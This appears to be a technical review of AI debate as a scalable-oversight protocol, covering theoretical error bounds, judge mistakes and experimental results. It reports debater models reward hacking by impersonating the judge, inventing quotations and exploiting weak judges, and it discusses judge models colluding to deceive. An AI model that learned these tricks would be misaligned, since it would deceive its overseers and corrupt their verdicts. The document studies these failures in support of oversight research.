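If new questions are plentiful, though, the developer gets a tighter bound by using them than by repeating debates on the same questions. Suppose A loses none of 64,000 judged debates. The 95% bound on wrong answers is 0.30% if each debate is on a different question, and 0.47% if there are 64 debates on each of 1,000 questions. Repetition is worthwhile when questions are scarce, or when the developer wants to find individual false answers and discard them.

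### What B and the judge still have to do

The bound assumes that B follows the prescribed strategy on new questions, but a trained B may not. Once A becomes honest, B loses whatever it picks, so its reward no longer favours random picking over, say, always picking the first sub-claim. If A then gave false answers with errors only in later sub-claims, its loss rate would be zero however often it answered wrongly.

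The developer can avoid this by having an ordinary program play B, since computing the weights and drawing a sub-claim require no knowledge of the subject. For a majority vote, a simple formula gives the weights. For an arbitrary rule, the program may have to consider every possible set of sub-claims, which is about a thousand sets for ten sub-claims but far too many for 99.

The judge must rule correctly on the final sub-claims, and somebody must also make sure that the sub-claims settle the question. Suppose A lists 99 papers and leaves out 200 others that contradict them. If every sub-claim about the listed papers is true, B has no false one to pick, and A wins with a false conclusion. Li and colleagues assume that the agreed rule rejects any breakdown of this kind and that people can easily verify whether a breakdown is valid. This is reasonable for a mathematical calculation, but in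 a research project, deciding which papers count may be as hard as judging the conclusion.

### Why the cost grows as ρ^d

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol for such arguments can do much better if the only way to learn a human judgment is to ask for it. This holds even if the judge and an honest B act as a single checker that sees A's entire breakdown of the question. If every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that is right at least 95% of the time must ask for at least 0.9 × ρ^d human judgments. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 58. The protocol needs 191 runs, with one judgment each, to catch a false answer 95% of the time, which is a little over three times that minimum.

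The proof shows that if the checker asks m questions, there is always some set of final sub-claims that could reverse the conclusion but that the checker examines with probability at most m/ρ^d. If the human judgments on exactly those sub-claims were reversed, the correct answer to the main question would change, but the checker would usually get the same evidence and give the same answer. The final sub-claims must be different questions, since otherwise one judgment could settle many of them. *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, 2013) had already developed the theory behind growth like that of ρ^d for functions built up in layers.

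B's questions count toward the limit, as do the judge's. In the earlier example, A miscounts the primes below one million and splits the range about twenty times. Each split has a sensitivity of 2, so if B picks halves at random, it catches the error in about one of every 2^20 (about one million) debates. B can catch the error every time by counting the primes itself, but it must then test hundreds of thousands of numbers, and each test counts as a question under the theorem.

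Other results shift work from the judge to the debaters. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), A writes out every step of a computation and B, which has unlimited computing power, points to a faulty one. For a computation with a million steps, the judge reads only about 23 bits. The protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) needs only a constant number of human judgments and works for debaters with limited computing power, but the debaters have to go through the full argument, which can have q^d steps.

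A protocol could also get below the limit if human judgment had some known structure. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show in *How to Avoid Debate* how much this can help, even without a B. If the source of answers is a low-degree polynomial, a verifier can check a long computation with a single question, as long as the system trying to deceive the verifier has limited computing power. They suggest converting databases into this form. Li and colleagues doubt that similar methods could work for human judgment, because using them would essentially require reading the code that implements that judgment. A trained model of the judge does have code, and B could consult the model as often as the developer's computing budget allows, but its answers are only predictions of what a person would decide.

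## When the judge makes mistakes

The guarantees for prover-estimator debate and for debate with a sensitivity check assume that the judge rules correctly on the final sub-claim, but real judges will sometimes be wrong. The harm depends on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern that a debater can learn.

Suppose many people judge the same debate independently. If each has a 60% chance of ruling correctly, a majority vote of 101 people is right about 98% of the time. Their errors are *random*, and asking more people removes them. If each has only a 40% chance, the same vote is wrong about 98% of the time. These errors are *systematic*, and asking more people makes the result worse. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that the biases of human evaluators can lead to systematic errors in scalable oversight.

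### Whether random errors average out

Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training. The arithmetic supports this if the judge is equally likely to err in every debate. Suppose payoffs are +1 and −1 and the judge reverses a random 10% of correct verdicts. If a pair of strategies has an average payoff of v under a perfect judge, its average payoff under this judge is 0.9v − 0.1v = 0.8v. Every average payoff shrinks by the same factor, so the best strategy against any opponent stays the same. An α-equilibrium under this judge is an α/0.8-equilibrium under a perfect one, so a slack of 0.02 becomes 0.025.

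Random errors weaken a bound more when it multiplies A's loss rate. In debate with a sensitivity check, if ρ = 4 and d = 3, A's wrong-answer rate is at most 64 times its loss rate. If the judge reverses 1% of rulings at random, an A that is always honest loses 1% of its debates, so the bound on its wrong-answer rate is 64%. A developer who knew the 1% exactly could subtract it before multiplying, but an error of 0.1 percentage points in that figure would move the bound by about 6.5 points.

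Averaging also fails if the debaters can influence how often the judge makes errors. Suppose the judge makes accidental errors in 10% of clear debates and 40% of confusing ones. If A defends a false answer, it wins 10% of the time by arguing clearly and 40% by arguing confusingly, so training rewards A for being confusing whenever it is wrong. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) suggests that a losing debater might complicate the debate on purpose to make the outcome more variable, as people do in games like Go. Each error would still be an accident, but on average the errors would favour false answers.

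### Why training finds the judge's mistakes

A developer can measure the judge's error rate on a sample of debates before training, but training then changes the debates. Suppose A can write many different arguments for a false answer, and the judge wrongly accepts 2% of them. A wins 2% of the time if it submits one at random, but 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87% of the time if it drafts 100 and submits the one most likely to convince the judge. The judge would still reject 98% of arguments drawn at random.

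Picking the highest-scoring of n drafts is a common way to improve a language model's answers. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes that the chosen draft outscores a new one with probability n/(n+1), or 99% for n = 99, while the loss in true quality can grow roughly as √n. The probability would still be 99% if the scores were pure noise, because each of the 100 drafts, including the new one, would be equally likely to score highest.

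Training debaters with a model of the human judge resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers fit a "reward model" to people's judgments and then train a system to score well on it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview of the method, concludes that a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't guarantee good results after training. The comparisons use responses from the old system, and training can shift the new system toward responses that the reward model overrates. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers a reward model that can't represent human judgment exactly. The version that best fits judgments of the old responses generally doesn't best fit judgments of the new ones, so training may miss the best policy even with unlimited data of the same kind.

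An early measurement of the judge's error rate is still informative if training doesn't change the debates much. If no debate is more than C times as common after training as it was in the tested distribution, the error rate can grow at most C-fold. An error rate of 2% could rise to 20% if C is 10, and to 100% if C is 50. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a similar limit on the harm from training on an imperfect reward. The limit is proportional to the variance of the reward's errors on the tested outputs, multiplied by the largest such ratio. The ratio must also cover policies trained on mixtures of the imperfect reward and the true one. For long debates the ratio can be enormous, because a trained debater may regularly produce arguments that its starting model would almost never have written.

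Developers usually penalise a model for drifting from its starting point, but the usual penalty, the KL divergence, limits only an average. Suppose training raises the share of A's arguments that exploit a certain weakness in the judge from one in a million to one in a hundred. The ratio C is 10,000, but the KL divergence is only about 0.08. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves for a family of preference-training methods that a small divergence from the initial model does not prevent reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in the reward. In its example, a poor option that was rare in the training data looks good by chance, and the trained model adopts it.

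The harm can also come late. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that in a wide range of environments, optimizing an imperfect reward first improves performance on the true objective and then worsens it. Accuracy could therefore look good halfway through training and decline later. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI systems that do safety research, and warns that optimization makes their mistakes tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch.

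### What a small error in payoffs costs

Let u(a, b) be A's expected payoff under the actual judge and v(a, b) its expected payoff under a perfect one. Suppose the two differ by at most β for every pair of strategies. If (a, b) is an α-equilibrium under the actual judge, then for any other strategy a′ that A could use,

v(a′, b) ≤ u(a′, b) + β ≤ u(a, b) + α + β ≤ v(a, b) + α + 2β.

The same argument applies to B, so the pair is an (α + 2β)-equilibrium of the ideal game. The judge's error adds to the slack in the same way as the sampling error τ, so with both errors the slack is α + 2τ + 2β. The developer can reduce τ by sampling more debates, but this doesn't reduce β.

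In prover-estimator debate, the stake on the final ruling is 1, so a wrong ruling changes A's payoff by at most 1. A β of 0.001 therefore corresponds to one wrong ruling in a thousand, if all the errors favour the same side. The bound on A's wrong-answer rate contains the term 2αρ^(d+1), and with ρ = 4 and d = 3, ρ^(d+1) is 256. Replacing α with α + 2β adds

4 × 0.001 × 256 = 1.024,

or 102%. The bound is then vacuous even if training was perfect.

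Going back to the proof of the bound halves this cost. The proof compares the payoff of the trained A with what an honest A would earn, and with what the trained A would earn against a better opponent, B′. The judge's errors can lower the honest payoff by β and raise the payoff against B′ by β. Carrying these two changes through the proof gives

**w ≤ 2ε + ηρ^(d+1) + 2αρ^(d+1) + 2βρ^(d+1).**

A β of 0.001 now adds 51 percentage points, and the bound becomes vacuous when β reaches about 0.002. These are worst-case calculations and do not come from Brown-Cohen and colleagues. The table shows how many wrong rulings the improved bound tolerates if they all favour the same side:

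| ρ | d | Wrong rulings that add 1 point to the bound | Wrong rulings that make it vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 32 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 in 51,200 | 1 in 512 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 in 819,200 | 1 in 8,192 |

The actual effect of the judge's errors may be much smaller. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, and the final ruling doesn't affect the payoffs if A has said that B's estimate is about right. But β is hard to measure. The proof requires the judge to be reliable when an honest A faces its toughest opponent and when the trained A faces B′. Training produced neither pair, so the developer can't measure β by checking the verdicts in the trained pair's own debates.

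### Faulty verdicts while the debaters are learning

The debaters discussed so far have finished training. A faulty verdict during training can also mislead debaters about what the judge accepts. Lechner and colleagues study what happens when debaters must learn the judge's rule from its verdicts and up to k of those verdicts contradict the rule.

In one of the paper's examples, the debaters face the same question in every round and have, say, 40 possible arguments. If the true answer is 1, exactly one argument proves it, and the judge rules for 1 whenever either debater uses it. If the true answer is 0, the judge always rules for 0. Two cooperating debaters can test two arguments per round, so they know the answer after 20 rounds. If they alternate between answering 0 and 1 until then, they make 10 mistakes. No deterministic strategy can guarantee fewer, so the debate learning dimension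 d is 10.

Now suppose that up to 10 verdicts may be faulty, and that a fault turns a ruling for 1 into a ruling for 0. One failed test no longer shows that an argument proves nothing. The debaters have to try each argument 11 times, which takes up to 220 rounds and leads to up to 110 mistakes. If the true answer is 0, both numbers reach their maximum even though the judge never made an error, because the debaters can't rule out that it did.

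Lechner and colleagues prove (Theorem 12) that for every d there are cases in which k faulty verdicts cause any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. Faults do much less damage in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after every round except the k faulty ones. It can keep its mistakes to k plus terms of order √(kL) and L, where L is the counterpart of d. Suppose 1% of 100,000 rounds are faulty, and L and d are both 10. Ignoring constant factors, an ordinary learner makes about 1,000 + 100 + 10 mistakes, an error rate of 1.1%. For debaters, k × d is 10,000, or 10% of the rounds. An ordinary learner gets information about the answer in every round, so one fault affects only a small part of what it learns. In the example with 40 arguments, only the round with the decisive argument can reveal that the answer is 1, so a fault in that round wastes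 the whole search.

An adversary chooses when these faults occur. In Theorem 11 they occur at random, but they still cause many mistakes. Every question there has the same answer, and for each question the judge rules correctly on three of the four possible combinations of arguments. Without faults, debaters who argue at random get a correct ruling 75% of the time. If they answer with the majority of past rulings, they make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many rounds they play. If the judge instead rules for the false answer in a random third of the rounds, whatever the debaters say, the chance of a correct ruling falls to 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. The verdicts are then no better than coin tosses, and the debaters are wrong half the time, or 1.5 times for every faulty round.

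These faults occur at random times but always favour the false answer. Suppose instead that a random third of the rulings are reversed, whichever way they would have gone. The chance of a correct ruling is then 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 7/12, or 58%. The debaters can still find the answer from the majority of past rulings, with fewer than 73 expected mistakes however long the run. This version changes more rulings (a third, compared with a quarter), but the debaters can average out the errors.

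Theorem 13 gives a limit that matches the k × d growth. Cooperating debaters can keep their expected mistakes to at most 16kd by running 4k copies of the best learner for a judge without faults. They give the majority's answer, let one randomly chosen copy pick the arguments, and show the verdict only to that copy, so the k faulty verdicts can mislead at most k copies. When the majority is wrong, at least 2k copies are wrong, and at least k of those have never received a faulty verdict. One of them therefore picks the arguments with probability at least 1/4. A copy that has never received a faulty verdict can make at most d mistakes in the rounds where it picks the arguments. Together these copies make at most 4kd mistakes, and the majority's expected total is at most four times that.

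With d = 10, this limit is 160 times the rate of faulty verdicts, so it is informative only if fewer than one verdict in 160 is faulty. The strategy also requires the debaters to cooperate and to know k in advance. Lechner and colleagues do not prove a similar limit for opponents trained to win.

### A careful judge who hears too little

A judge can also reach a false conclusion by reasoning correctly from incomplete evidence. In Kovařík and Carey's *feature debates*, each debater states its probability that the answer is yes, then reveals up to N facts. The judge starts with accurate probabilities and updates them correctly, and the debater whose stated probability is closer to the judge's final one wins. The debaters don't lie about the facts, since the judge could check a disputed one.

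Suppose the question is whether all 20 components of a machine work. Each has an independent 50% chance of working, and each debater may report on 10 things. All 20 do work. An honest debater reports 10 working components, while its opponent talks about something irrelevant. The judge then thinks the chance that all 20 work is (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%. Saying "almost certainly not" is therefore the best strategy, and at equilibrium both debaters say it, although the correct answer is yes. If each debater could make 20 reports, the honest one could prove its case alone. Kovařík and Carey prove that N reports per debater are enough if the answer depends on at most N facts. If it depends on one more, the error can be as large as possible.

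If the 50% figure is accurate, this failure is very rare, because all 20 components work in only about one machine in a million. It becomes common if the judge's starting belief is wrong. For example, if each component works 99% of the time but the judge still believes 50%, all 20 work in 82% of machines, and the judge gets every one of those wrong.

The example also depends on the judge ignoring that debaters choose their evidence strategically, as Kovařík and Carey acknowledge. A judge who noticed that the opponent never named a broken component would suspect that there isn't one. It would also help if A could claim that all 20 components work, because B would then have to name one that doesn't, and the judge could check it. Kovařík and Carey leave such high-level claims out of their model but call them critical to the success of debate.

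The question of whether the *number* of working components is even or odd is harder. The judge's belief stays at 50% until the last component is known, and the judge learns nothing from the opponent's silence, since no single component is evidence for either side. With 10 reports each, the answer with the highest reward is 50%, which is equally far from "yes" and "no". High-level claims would help here too, because A could say whether the number is even or odd in each half of the machine and B could dispute one half, as in the example of counting primes.

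A dishonest debater can also use up the honest one's time. It might report an unlikely fault, such as an open valve, that would be fatal without an equally unlikely remedy, such as a second valve behind it. The honest debater needs one report for each remedy, so ten such faults would use up all ten reports.

Kovařík and Carey offer a warning sign that can be used without knowing the correct answer. If swapping the order in which the debaters speak changes their payoffs a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth. Passing this check is only weak evidence that the answer is right, though, because in both questions about the 20 components the order makes no difference and the equilibrium answer is wrong.

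In some debates the developer can bound how much the missing evidence could change the judge's confidence. Suppose the arguments are independent pieces of evidence and each debater gives its strongest ones first. The judge ends up 90% sure, or at odds of 9 to 1, with ten arguments unheard. If the last argument from each side changed the odds by a factor of at most 1.1, the ten unheard arguments can lower the odds to no less than 9/1.1^10, or about 3.5 to 1. A judge who heard everything would still be at least about 78% sure.

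Recursive debate can also miss a word changing meaning between claims, because the judge sees only the final sub-claim. A could argue that a drug has a significant effect and that doctors should prescribe drugs with significant effects, using "significant" to mean "unlikely to be due to chance" in the first claim and "large" in the second. Both claims may be true as A means them, so the judge could rule correctly on either and A would still win with a false conclusion. Buhl and colleagues note that prover-estimator debate doesn't prevent this kind of trick, although some protocols with cross-examination do.

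### Letting B overrule the judge

Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block claims that people are likely to get systematically wrong. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, turns this into a rule. Suppose people get at most 10% of the relevant questions wrong, but nobody knows which ones. B may then choose up to 10% of the questions and change the judge's answers to them however it likes. If A can win whatever B chooses, it would also win under any pattern of errors of that size, including the real one.

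In the earlier example, 66 of the 99 papers support a certain assumption. If B may overrule the judge on up to 10% of the papers, it can reverse nine, which leaves A with 57 and still a majority. At 20%, B could reverse 19, and A would lose with 47. So even when its answer is true, A needs more than a bare majority of the papers to win.

In this example, the 10% is a share of the papers in the debate. UK AISI points out that a developer could instead measure the error rate on the questions people normally answer, and that the two rates can be very different. Suppose people are wrong on 1% of normal questions. Trained debaters could steer every debate into that 1%, and the judge would then be wrong every time. The developer can observe which questions the trained debates lead to, but would have to assume that people answer nearly all of those questions correctly, which is in doubt.

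Setting the limit as a share of the questions people normally answer can also give B too much power. A reader of the post objects that if B chooses where to overrule the judge after seeing the question, it can choose everything relevant to the debate. This objection applies to the post's protocol, which begins with the question. All 99 papers are a tiny share of the questions people normally answer, so even a 1% limit would let B overrule the judge on every paper. A could then win only if it could prove its answer without human judgment. B could therefore make A lose with most true answers, though it couldn't make A win with a false one.

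Another reader asks how to set the limit for questions without an answer key. A respondent suggests putting more resources into some questions, for instance by giving a team of experts more time, and using their answers to estimate how often ordinary judgments are wrong. Otherwise, the developer could raise the limit until debate stops being useful and then lower it slightly, which the respondent concedes "isn't amazing." This second method sets the limit by how much interference honest debaters can withstand, and the judge's real error rate may be higher.

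B also can't list every question it would overrule. UK AISI proposes freezing a copy of B at the start and asking it about each question separately, resetting it every time so its choices can't depend on one another. The developer can check the copy on random questions. If it overrules none of 300, the developer can be 95% confident that it overrules less than 1% of questions overall. But the frozen copy must have worked out in advance which answers to distrust, which could be very hard. The post offers no finished method for building up these choices during the debate, and its equilibrium result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

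### Testing the judge on questions with known answers

Buhl and colleagues propose trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can compare the judge's rulings with the truth. They leave open how low the rate of systematic error must be. For prover-estimator debate with ρ = 4 and d = 3, the table above puts the limit at one wrong ruling in 51,200. To show with 95% confidence that a judge is this reliable, a developer would need about 153,000 labelled rulings with no errors. With ρ = 2, about 9,600 would be enough.

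Trial debates between people or untrained models would miss the effect of training. To measure it, the developer can train debaters against the judge on questions with an answer key, keep the key out of the reward, and then count false wins. This would reveal tricks that the debaters learned on those questions, but Buhl and colleagues accept that results from mathematics may not carry over to questions without known answers. For those questions, they suggest checking whether the judgments look reasonable and whether the judge falls for known biases, though this would miss any bias nobody has thought of.

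If a model stands in for the human judge, the developer must also bound the difference between the two. Suppose human errors shift payoffs by up to 0.001 and the model's differences from human judgment shift them by up to another 0.001. Then β can be 0.002, which makes the bound with ρ = 4 and d = 3 vacuous. Buhl and colleagues worry most about a model that deliberately misrepresents human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. They suggest testing whether the judge model is capable of such deception, but doubt that this approach will work for sufficiently capable models.

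## Experiments that measured both win rate and accuracy

On questions with an answer key, researchers can record both who won a debate and whose answer was true. Most such experiments assign each debater an answer to defend, so they test how well the judge can tell a true answer from a false one. Fewer experiments have let debaters choose their own answers, as they would in real use.

### Training debaters to defend an assigned answer

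*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used multiple-choice questions about short stories. One copy of a model defended the correct answer and another the most tempting wrong one. Both could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Each debater gave two speeches, the first without seeing its opponent's.

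The debaters were versions of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model, which the researchers trained further on human verdicts. Before this training, the judge agreed with a lone adviser 72% of the time, although the adviser was right only half the time. The training also made the judge's stated confidence a better guide to how often it was right, and that confidence served as the debaters' reward. At each turn, a debater wrote two speeches for the same side, and training made the more successful one more likely. Debaters did not choose which answer to defend, so training never rewarded that choice.

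On 433 new questions, the debater's win rate against an average version of itself from the training run rose from 31% to 67%. The fully trained version beat the initial one 82.5% of the time. The judge picked the correct answer 4 percentage points more often when two copies of the trained version debated than when two copies of the initial version did. Arnesen and colleagues report that Anthropic's earlier attempt to train debaters, in 2023, did not significantly raise judge accuracy.

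They also trained a model for *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer without an opponent. The assigned answer was correct half the time. Training raised how often the adviser convinced the judge from 36% to about 50%, but the judge became no more accurate.

Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that refutation made judges more accurate, though in theory it is why debate does better than consultancy. The judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant, 75% when it read two consultants arguing for opposite answers, and 77% in debates. The two consultants never saw each other's arguments, so most of the improvement came from hearing both sides. Verdicts were equally accurate in debates with a single speech each, which leave no room for refutation. Training did change the use of evidence, as the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story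 after training, while the consultant quoted fewer.

At an accuracy of 77%, 100 debates fill the table of true and false answers, won and lost, as follows:

| | Wins | Loses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debater with the true answer | 77 | 23 | 100 |
| Debater with the false answer | 23 | 77 | 100 |

All four cells come from measurements, but the experimenters set the totals on the right so that half of all answers are false, whatever the debaters learn. The experiment therefore can't measure a wrong-answer rate.

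### How much depends on hidden information

Earlier work improved debaters by selection instead of training. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had a model write up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. They also used story questions with assigned answers, and tested on questions that they had not used to tune the debaters' prompts. The judges chose the correct answer this often:

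| | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues then ranked 20 debaters by how often they won. The more persuasive debaters gained a larger advantage from arguing for the true answer, so judges were more accurate when two copies of a persuasive debater debated each other. More persuasive consultants, by contrast, made judges less accurate.

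These judges couldn't read the story, so without help they were mostly guessing between two answers, and any genuine quotation told them something new. A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time. The debates therefore recovered much of the accuracy lost by hiding the text, but the experiment doesn't show that debate would help a judge who has all the information but can't follow the reasoning.

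Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks with 128 questions each, without training the debaters. When an article was hidden from the judge, the judge answered more accurately with debate than alone, but debate did not beat letting the judge read the article. On mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, debate improved accuracy little or not at all over asking the judge directly. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but Kenton and colleagues consider that an easy comparison to win, because the consultant argues for a false answer half the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, an accuracy measured on 128 questions has a margin of error of 12 percentage points, so small differences on a single task could be due to chance.

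A later study may explain the mixed results. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate between untrained models helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Hiding a text from the judge gives the critic that advantage automatically.

### What a debater would do if it could choose

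A more accurate judge doesn't necessarily make a debater lie less often if the debater can choose its answer. Judge accuracy is an average over questions, but training rewards the debater for choosing, on each question, the answer that is more likely to win.

Suppose training raises judge accuracy from 73% to 77%, a gain as large as the one Arnesen and colleagues measured. Suppose also that the debater can then choose its side, and that an equally skilled opponent defends the other one. The invented figures below show what could happen:

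| | How often the true side wins | Judge accuracy | Free debater's win rate | Free debater's wrong-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 73% on every question | 73% | 73% | 0% |
| After | 95% on four questions in five, 5% on the fifth | 77% | 95% | 20% |

Before training, the debater does better by telling the truth on every question, but afterwards it does better by lying on one question in five. Its wrong-answer rate therefore rises from zero to 20%, even though its win rate and the judge's accuracy have both improved. Successful lies similarly clustered on particular confusions in the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits.

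The judge's accuracy does set an upper limit on this kind of lying. A lie pays only on questions where the true side wins less than half the time. If such questions make up a share f of the total, the judge is right in at most half the debates on them and in at most all the debates on the rest. Its accuracy is then at most 1 − f/2, so

f ≤ 2 × (1 − judge accuracy).

If judges are 77% accurate, a debater that chooses its own side can lie on up to 46% of questions. At the 88% accuracy of Khan and colleagues' human judges, it can lie on up to 24%. These limits do not come from either paper, and they assume that the debates stay as they were when the experimenters assigned the sides. Training with a choice of side would change the debates, because the debater could specialise in questions where lies succeed.

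*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) proposes measuring the "agent score difference", which is how much a protocol favours telling the truth over deceiving. This is closer than judge accuracy to the incentive that matters, but reporting only the average can hide the same problem. In the second row of the table, the true side wins far more often overall, yet lying is the better choice on a fifth of the questions.

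Kenton and colleagues let one debater choose which answer to defend, in a version they call *open debate*. It defended the answer that the same model gave when asked the question directly, and its opponent defended the other answer. Compared with consultancy in which a lone consultant chose its answer, the judge rejected the chosen answer much more often when it was false, but did slightly worse when it was true. The consultant was equally convincing whether it had chosen correctly or not.

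This design fills all four cells of the table, and the model's own accuracy determines how many answers are false. But the model chose the answer it thought was correct and got no reward for winning, so its false answers were mostly honest mistakes. The experiment therefore measures how often a mistaken answer wins the debate, not how often training would teach a debater to defend an answer it knows is false.

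### Training a debater that writes its own answer

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a team at Google DeepMind trained the debaters and let A choose its own answer. A, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem. B, the same model with different instructions, criticises the solution within a word limit that varies by run from 50 to 150. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, votes eight times on whether A's final answer is correct. A's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and B's is the remaining share. The rewards don't depend on the answer key. The team trained on a random half of the problems and tested A on the other half.

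They compared this with two other ways of training A. In one, the same judge voted without hearing from B. In the other, A's reward came straight from the answer key, which shows roughly how well any judge could do. At its best point in training, A did as follows on the new problems:

| Source of A's reward | Accuracy | Wrong-answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 27.4% |
| Judge after B's criticism | 74.7% | 25.3% |
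| Answer key | 77.3% | 22.7% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The difference was larger after accuracy peaked. A's accuracy levelled off near its peak when B was present, but fell with the judge alone even as A's reward kept rising. This matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

The runs without B show how a win rate can rise while the answers get worse. A learned to insert comments posing as the judge or as B. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When B took part, A didn't develop these tricks, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

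Human evaluators can be misled in a similar way. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied models that answered questions about stories or wrote programs. Training with a learned reward increased human approval of the models' output by more than it increased correctness. The study also measured how often people approved of a wrong output, which is the false-win cell of the table for a model with no opponent. It calculated this rate only on tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training. Otherwise, a change in the mix of wrong answers could look like a change in persuasiveness.

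The DeepMind team tracked the judge's reliability with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, a number calculated from all four cells. It is 1 if verdicts always match the truth and 0 if the two are unrelated. In the running example, with 90 false wins and 20 true answers that lost, it is 0.34. A's loss rate, its wrong-answer rate and this coefficient together determine every cell. The coefficient fell steadily when the judge worked alone but remained stable for much longer in debate.

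The comparison has weaknesses. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained A to solve problems, so slower learning may account for some of the delay in exploiting the judge. The team used the same answer key to pick each run's best point and to measure accuracy. It estimated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledges that this estimate is overconfident because it treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

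The gain also depended on keeping B's criticism short. In early runs without a word limit, B won almost every debate by writing at length, and A's accuracy collapsed, according to the blog post accompanying *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The word limit prevented this, but it may also stop B from explaining a subtle error. The paper also describes another study of debate training on mathematics, in which B exploited the judge with spurious criticism. When true answers lose this way, A's loss rate can be much higher than its wrong-answer rate.

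### Tricks that carry over to new questions

In the DeepMind experiments, the gap between A's reward on training problems and on new ones was much smaller when the reward came from a judge than when it came from the answer key, whether or not B took part. Cutting the training set to a fifth of its size widened this difference.

The team's explanation is that a weakness in the judge may be the same on every question, while mathematical skill is more specific to each problem. For example, a solution that impersonates the judge works as well on geometry as on algebra. So a small generalization gap in the win rate can be a sign that A has learned a trick that works on every question, even as its answers get worse.

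This also limits what researchers can learn from selecting arguments without training. Arcadia Alignment did this in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 criticisms of each solution, and a weaker model judged every pair. The group could then calculate, for example, what would happen if A submitted the most convincing of ten solutions and B replied with the most damaging of ten criticisms. A wrote its own answers, but the group used the same questions to select answers and to measure accuracy. As the group points out, the method therefore can't detect a trick that A learns on some questions and reuses on others.

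On ten programming questions, choosing solutions by the judge's opinion alone raised A's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding B's criticism reversed the fall in accuracy. On puzzles about coloured grids, the same selection by the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 points. A further round, in which A answered B's criticism, helped on both tasks but reduced accuracy on formal mathematical proofs.

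### Whether B has to be trained

In Arcadia's experiment, an ordinary B was about as useful as one that always used its best criticism. The difference was too small to measure reliably with so few questions. The DeepMind team, by contrast, considers it essential to train B alongside A, because in its preliminary runs an A trained against a fixed B did no better than an A trained with the judge alone.

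The difference between the two methods may explain the disagreement. A is unlikely to discover what a fixed B always misses by selecting among 50 solutions to one question, but training over many questions lets A find such a weakness and keep exploiting it. The same happens in Lechner and colleagues' example of a B that always concedes.

The DeepMind team tested whether the debaters were still improving by having versions of A and B from slightly different points in training play each other. After about 40% of training, neither side was clearly improving or obviously cycling. This is consistent with an approximate equilibrium, but comparing nearby versions gives no useful bound on α.

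The team also tested whether B could help the judge if it knew the truth, by training B with the answer key on solutions from a fixed A. B learned to recognise wrong answers reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The regret bound requires a B that can make false answers lose, and B may fail to do that even when it recognises them.

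None of these experiments tests the theorems about prover-estimator debate or debate with a sensitivity check, because their protocols don't break answers into sub-claims. Guan and Hou trained models on prover-estimator debate, but they report no accuracy for final answers on held-out questions, so the table can't include their results.

### Fewer wrong answers or fewer lies

A's accuracy can rise because it lies less or because it gets better at mathematics. The DeepMind team partly separated these causes by instructing A to give a wrong final answer. At first A complied, and sometimes its solution even mentioned the instruction. During training it learned to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as when it was not given the instruction. This happened both with and without B. A probably learned to ignore the instruction because solving the problem correctly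 was an easier way to win than defending a deliberate error.

The team calls this a relatively mild test. An instruction to lie is easy to unlearn, and a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might behave differently. B's behavior also shows that debate can improve A's answers without making the debaters honest. When the judge was weakened so that it couldn't reason at length, B invented quotations and falsely accused A of misreading the question. Letting A reply brought A's accuracy nearly back to its level with the stronger judge, but A, too, started using capital letters and making accusations.

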